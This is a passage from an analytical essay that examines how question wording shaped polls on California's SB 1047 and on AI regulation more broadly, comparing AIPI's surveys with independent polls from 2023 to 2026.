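The bill's supporters ignored this uncertainty. In his statement with the July results, Colson called them a "decisive public mandate". The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described the support as "broad and overwhelming". Scott Wiener's office wrote that polling had repeatedly shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support" and that tech workers supported the bill even more than the general public did. In July, however, Republicans supported it by only 44% to 33%. AIPI put support at 64%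 among tech workers and 58% among everyone else, but a six-point difference between groups means little when the margin of error is ±5.2 points even for the whole sample.

### The poll AIPI wrote with Dean Ball

By September, critics had attacked the earlier polls that showed wide support for SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute responded by asking an opponent of the bill, Ball, to help write the next one. Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and wrote *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter about AI and governance. He supported AI development and was sceptical of regulating it. He was a serious opponent. He later advised the White House on AI, and after he left, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* still called him a "prominent SB 1047 critic".

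Colson and Ball first told respondents that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance from developers of large models, create a state board, and let the attorney general bring civil actions. They then presented the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents thought essential for competition, innovation and even safety research. They presented the supporters' case last, including warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of the respondents, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) were in favour.

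The supporters' lead shrank as respondents heard more from the critics. Colson and Ball added the arguments that AI laws should deal with current harms and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government, then asked which side people agreed with more. The supporters led by 54% to 28%. Respondents then saw who was on each side. The supporters included Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the *Los Angeles Times*. The critics included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and many start-ups and investors. After seeing these lists, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics, while 19% were unsure.

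Support fell most among Democrats, from 68% for the bill to 50% siding with its named supporters. Among Republicans, it fell from 53% to 47%. Naming Pelosi and Musk may not explain all of the drop, because Colson and Ball also added new arguments to this question, including one about vague language that would burden smaller companies.

They also asked whether California should act if Congress did not. Voters preferred that to leaving AI regulation to the federal government alone, by 47% to 34%. The Chamber had reported that 51% said AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. The two results are compatible, because someone can prefer a national law and still want a state law if there is no national one.

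Scott Alexander, a blogger who backed the bill, called the poll an "adversarial collaboration" in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, meaning a study that opponents design together so that neither can blame the method. Ball's comments after the veto, which Alexander quotes at length, are about strategy, not the poll. Ball suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits and whistleblower protections. He also warned AI-safety campaigners against allying with unions and anti-technology groups, although he said it might be the easiest path "given public sentiment about AI". He apparently accepted that the public was wary of AI but still thought SB 1047 was the wrong response.

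The joint wording is the fairest of the seven, though imperfect. Respondents read the bill's full name, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which makes the bill sound appealing. The supporters' argument came last, and biological weapons are easier to picture than the centralisation of an industry. But Colson and Ball also weakened the case for the bill by leaving out the $100 million threshold, which would have reassured anyone worried about small companies.

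### Wording against chance

Support was 28% in the Chamber's poll and 62% in the joint poll, a gap of 34 points. The stated margins of error were ±3.09 and ±3.5. To get the margin for the difference between two separate samples, one squares the two margins, adds them and takes the square root:

√(3.09² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.7 points.

If both polls had been measuring the same level of support, chance alone would have put their results more than 4.7 points apart about one time in twenty. The actual gap was 34 points, which chance would almost never produce. The polls used online panels rather than true random samples, so the real uncertainty is larger, but even tripling the 4.7-point margin would leave most of the gap unexplained.

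Timing can't explain much of the gap either, because AIPI found 65% support on 4–5 August, less than a week before the Chamber's poll began. The "neutral" option lowered the Chamber's figure somewhat, but even if every neutral respondent had been a supporter, support would have reached only 54%. The remaining explanation is what people read before they answered. Nobody can tell how much the description of the bill, the missing arguments and the earlier question about jobs each contributed, because the Chamber's respondents got all three. A split-sample test, which gives different versions to random halves of one sample, could have separated their effects.

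By contrast, support was 59% in AIPI's July poll and 62% in the joint poll, a gap well within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 6.3 points by the same calculation. Ball's help with the wording made no detectable difference to support. This is good evidence against the idea that AIPI had manufactured its majority by leaving out the other side, at least on this bill.

It is weaker evidence of what Californians thought before a pollster contacted them. Bold Decision found that 87% had heard a lot or some about AI recently, but neither its published questions nor AIPI's July questionnaire asked whether people had heard of SB 1047. A fair description can show which way people who hadn't heard of the bill lean after a minute's reading. That helps a legislator who wants to know whether voters would accept a vote for the bill once they heard the reasons. It can't show that they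 wanted the bill beforehand, or that they would still support it after months of advertisements from both sides. The question that named endorsers was the most like a campaign of any in these polls, and support on it fell below half.

A poll can describe the bill fairly and still not show how much people cared about it. In July, AIPI asked respondents whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a state representative who had supported SB 1047. The most common answer, at 47%, was that it wouldn't make a difference, while 38% said they would be more likely and 16% said less likely.

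## Do other surveys find the same support for regulation?

Support for SB 1047 differed by 34 points depending on how the question was worded. Pollsters who varied the wording of broader questions about AI found much smaller effects. The earliest of these tests date from April 2023, four months before AIPI published its first poll.

### Tests of wording in 2023

Soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI models, YouGov divided its respondents into three groups and asked each whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One group got only the question, and 58% supported a pause. Another first read about the letter, and 61% did. A third read about the letter and a short statement from opponents, and 60% did. Differences of two or three points could easily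 be chance, so the background information made little or no difference. YouGov sensibly limited that conclusion to the wordings it had tried. All three groups were asked about the same short pause, so the test can't show whether describing the policy differently would have changed support.

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with ties to the effective altruism movement, put a similar question to 2,444 US adults that month. To reduce the pressure to agree, it wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and added that others disagreed. It found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against, while 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. Among people who took a side, about two-thirds supported the pause, compared with about three-quarters in YouGov's version with both arguments. The softer wording may well have reduced support for the pause.

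Rethink Priorities also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and 70% said yes while 21% said no. Monmouth University asked nearly the same question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Wording can't explain much of that 15-point gap. The two pollsters used different samples, and between the two polls OpenAI released GPT-4 and the pause letter made the news. Either the samples or the events could have raised the figure, which is a reason not to rely on the exact size of any one majority.

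### Pollsters with no stake in AI policy

By 2026, pollsters who do not campaign on AI were asking questions close to AIPI's. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a randomly recruited panel in spring (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026) and mostly the same people again in summer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about safety standards (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about the speed of AI development (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The last two rows of the table come from AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), for comparison.

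| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | The same | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
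| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC | September | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | A formal safety review before release, with arguments from both sides | 65% support, 19% oppose |
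| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | The same people | A choice between "no regulation" and "regulatory guardrails" | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation |

AIPI's results are in line with those of the other surveys. AIPI found 65% support for a formal safety review, and the highest figure in the table is from Quinnipiac.

Quinnipiac has no stake in the answer, but its question was easy to agree with, so that 86% is less impressive than it looks. Quinnipiac did mention a drawback, slower development, but many respondents would have considered it a benefit. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. "Independent safety standards" is also an appealing phrase, and Quinnipiac didn't ask who would write the standards or pay for them.

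Annenberg and AP-NORC both offered "about right" as an answer, and roughly a quarter of people chose it. AIPI left out that answer in January 2024, which probably inflated its 77% for more regulation but doesn't seem to have created the lead. In both Annenberg surveys and AP-NORC's poll, people who took a side favoured more regulation or slower development by about eight to one.

The independent polls found larger differences between the parties than AIPI did. AIPI titled one part of its June report "Partisan differences are negligible", but in Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said government had done too little. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The gap nearly disappears when a pollster describes a particular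 proposal. For example, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported the formal safety review that AIPI asked about. Perhaps Democrats answer the broader questions partly as a judgement on President Trump, who has resisted slowing AI down.

### AIPI's June survey up close

The AI Policy Institute wrote that it had measured preferences mainly through forced choices, "with each option paired against its strongest objection", and that it had included no questions designed to push an opinion. The full wording of the questions only partly supports this. On eight questions, AIPI gave the case for and against a proposal, and support ranged from 55% for shared international safety standards to 71% for mandatory testing before release. On three others, it gave no opposing case, and agreement ranged from 82% to 86%. In one of those three, AIPI stated as fact that "there is a serious risk of losing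 control" of AI and then asked whether Congress should address it, so anyone who doubted the risk had to disagree with the whole statement.

The choice between guardrails and no regulation is not very balanced either. AIPI said the guardrails would stop AI from being used to make bioweapons or from escaping human control, but it mentioned no drawbacks. A company that dislikes regulation could fairly say that the question leaves out its strongest objection.

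AIPI also said that majorities supported oversight however the question was worded. It reported support between 59% and 78% across eight versions, which it said came from split-sample experiments. But the eight questions cover different policies, and the toplines don't mark any of them as asked of only part of the sample, although they mark other questions this way. The range therefore doesn't isolate the effect of wording as YouGov's test did. In 2023, AIPI checked its panel by paying YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were close. That is good evidence that AIPI's respondents were not unusual, but a leading question would have influenced YouGov's respondents too.

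In AIPI's polling, support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. When the choice was between allowing data centres locally with no AI-specific rules and not allowing them at all, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%. Similarly, a temporary ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to guardrails by 66% to 21%. AIPI concluded that people choosing the ban were mostly rejecting the unregulated alternative. It deserves credit for making this comparison and for not putting the 63% in a headline.

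### Comparing 2026 with AIPI's early polls

These 2026 surveys can't prove that AIPI was right in 2023 or 2024, because support for rules may have grown since then. In that time, Congress has fought over whether to block state AI laws, data centres have become an issue in local and national politics, and heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. Quinnipiac polled after a wave of warnings about rogue AI agents.

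Pew Research Center (2026) offers a better comparison, having asked Americans about AI in almost the same words since 2021. In a survey that began ten days after AIPI's launch survey ended, Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 10% were more excited, and 36% felt both equally. In AIPI's survey, 62% were concerned, 21% were excited and 16% were neutral. Pew's "equally" option evidently drew people from both sides, and AIPI's share of concerned voters looks about ten points high by comparison. Even so, concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about five to one in Pew's survey and three to one in AIPI's.

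Pew's figure for concern had jumped from 38% in December 2022, so the change in mood came before AIPI began polling. It has barely changed since, and was again 52% in June 2026. In AIPI's surveys, concern was 56% in June 2026, slightly lower than at the launch. More recent polls may show a new rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on interviews in September, after Pew had finished.

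Opinion within each party has changed more than opinion overall. In May 2024, AIPI found that 76% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats wanted to stop or significantly slow AI. By September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The questions differ, but the reversal probably has something to do with the change of president, and it suggests that neither party's view is settled.

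### When people hear both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation ran the fullest test of whether one-sided information produces the support for regulation. It surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The questionnaire, which took about 20 minutes, is in its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents first read a briefing on what AI can do, including possible medical benefits and economic growth, and on the harms that worry people. They then considered a proposal to require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover, to pass a test before use.

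They read five arguments for this proposal and five against, alternating and ending with one against, and rated how convincing each was. The opposing arguments included claims that the proposal would raise prices and hold back innovation, that private companies could act faster, and that the officials running the tests could be politically biased. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that experts from each side checked the material for accuracy and balance and confirmed that the arguments were the strongest available.

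Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each opposing argument convincing, and between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing. For the first pair of arguments alone, at least four in ten respondents must have found both convincing. When asked for a final answer, 79% favoured the tests and 20% opposed them. Support was 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats.

Support did not collapse here, which suggests that AIPI's majorities did not depend on hiding the costs. The Maryland researchers had also asked about the same proposals in March 2024, between AIPI's January and May polls. They found that 81% supported testing and 77% supported government audits of programs already in use. When AIPI asked about an auditing body in September 2023, 64% supported it and many were undecided.

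The 79% is still partly a product of the format, because respondents had no "not sure" option. When they rated the proposal from 0 to 10 just beforehand, 70% put it above the midpoint, 15% called it just tolerable and 15% put it lower. The supporters' arguments were also more vivid, with one describing a real program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, while the opponents' arguments were mostly general principles. And the proposal was about programs that make decisions about people's lives, so the result is much weaker evidence of support for AIPI's rules for the most powerful models, whose worst harms have not happened.

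The Institute for Family Studies, which favours AI safeguards and has campaigned against blocking state AI laws, also says it made its survey questions as neutral as possible. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the institute's survey of almost 6,200 people. Several respondents complained in the comments that the survey favoured the industry, and one called it "clearly biased pro-AI". These complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because people who comment at the end of a survey tend to have strong feelings and Toscano and Stone did not count the comments systematically. They do suggest that the questions weren't flagrantly hostile to AI. Offered four descriptions of AI, 36% of voters chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting".

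### From regulation in general to particular rules

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys mainly from the United States and Britain and found general support for careful management of AI. People who favour regulation may still disagree about the rules. The review also found that people had only low to middling trust in technology companies, and often little more in governments, to manage AI well.

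Support for holding AI companies liable depends on the harm, so a legislator can't learn from one overall figure where voters would limit liability. AIPI reported in 2023 that 73% would hold AI companies liable for harm. Toscano and Stone asked about major fines or penalties in five specific cases. In four of them, support was 70% where an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69% where one went rogue and shut down a power plant, 58% where one caused a serious error in a legal case, and only 43% where one gave a student wrong study help.

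Voters are also less sure who should make the rules. Annenberg found in spring that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15% wanted the states to, while a third were not sure. In June, AIPI offered a compromise in which states could regulate AI until Congress passed a law, and half of its respondents chose it. Another 20% wanted states to set their own rules, and 16% wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Both results fit a public that wants regulation but has few firm views on which level of government should be responsible for it.

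### Extinction and the ballot box

The critics have a stronger case for doubting that these majorities reflect widespread alarm about extinction. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, only 4% of respondents named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for pandemics. Seven in ten worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

The share who expect a catastrophe depends heavily on the question. In AIPI's launch survey, 76% agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. That spring, YouGov had asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, with no time limit, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. When Rethink Priorities set a limit of 50 years, 22% called extinction at least moderately likely, and 9% did with a limit of ten years. These results are compatible, but only the last two give much indication of how soon people expect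 extinction.

Rethink Priorities also found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected more harm than good. This supports the critics less than it appears to, because responses were unusually sensitive to how the poll described AI or which answers it offered. Two months earlier, Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves" and found only 9% expecting more good than harm. Opinion may also have become more negative since these polls. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm.

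Campaigners have reached a similar conclusion about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and extinction was the weakest of six themes. The method only ranks messages against each other, so warnings about extinction may still persuade some people. Weiss-Blatt criticises this kind of message testing, but the result suggests that warnings about extinction are not what made regulation popular.

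Support for regulation has not yet made AI a leading issue for voters. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but just 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI off their list, though the title's "don't care" is too strong, since people can care about an issue outside their top two.

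Polls around the November 2026 midterm elections gave similar results. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The day before the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

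Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, close to the 76% who preferred a pro-regulation candidate in AIPI's January 2024 poll. These results show which position is more popular, but voters who prefer it may still choose a candidate based on another issue, such as grocery prices.

Toscano and Stone came closer to measuring an effect on votes. They randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether the position made people more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Support for holding companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Support for a federal block on state AI laws hurt Republicans, but only in the states where Trump was strongest. Toscano and Stone rightly advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt", because respondents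 were considering a single AI policy and not the other issues that might decide their vote.

In AIPI's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this doesn't show that they intended to base their own votes on it. Their prediction is most likely to come true over local data centres. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in Annenberg's surveys. The share who said government had done too little to regulate AI rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance.
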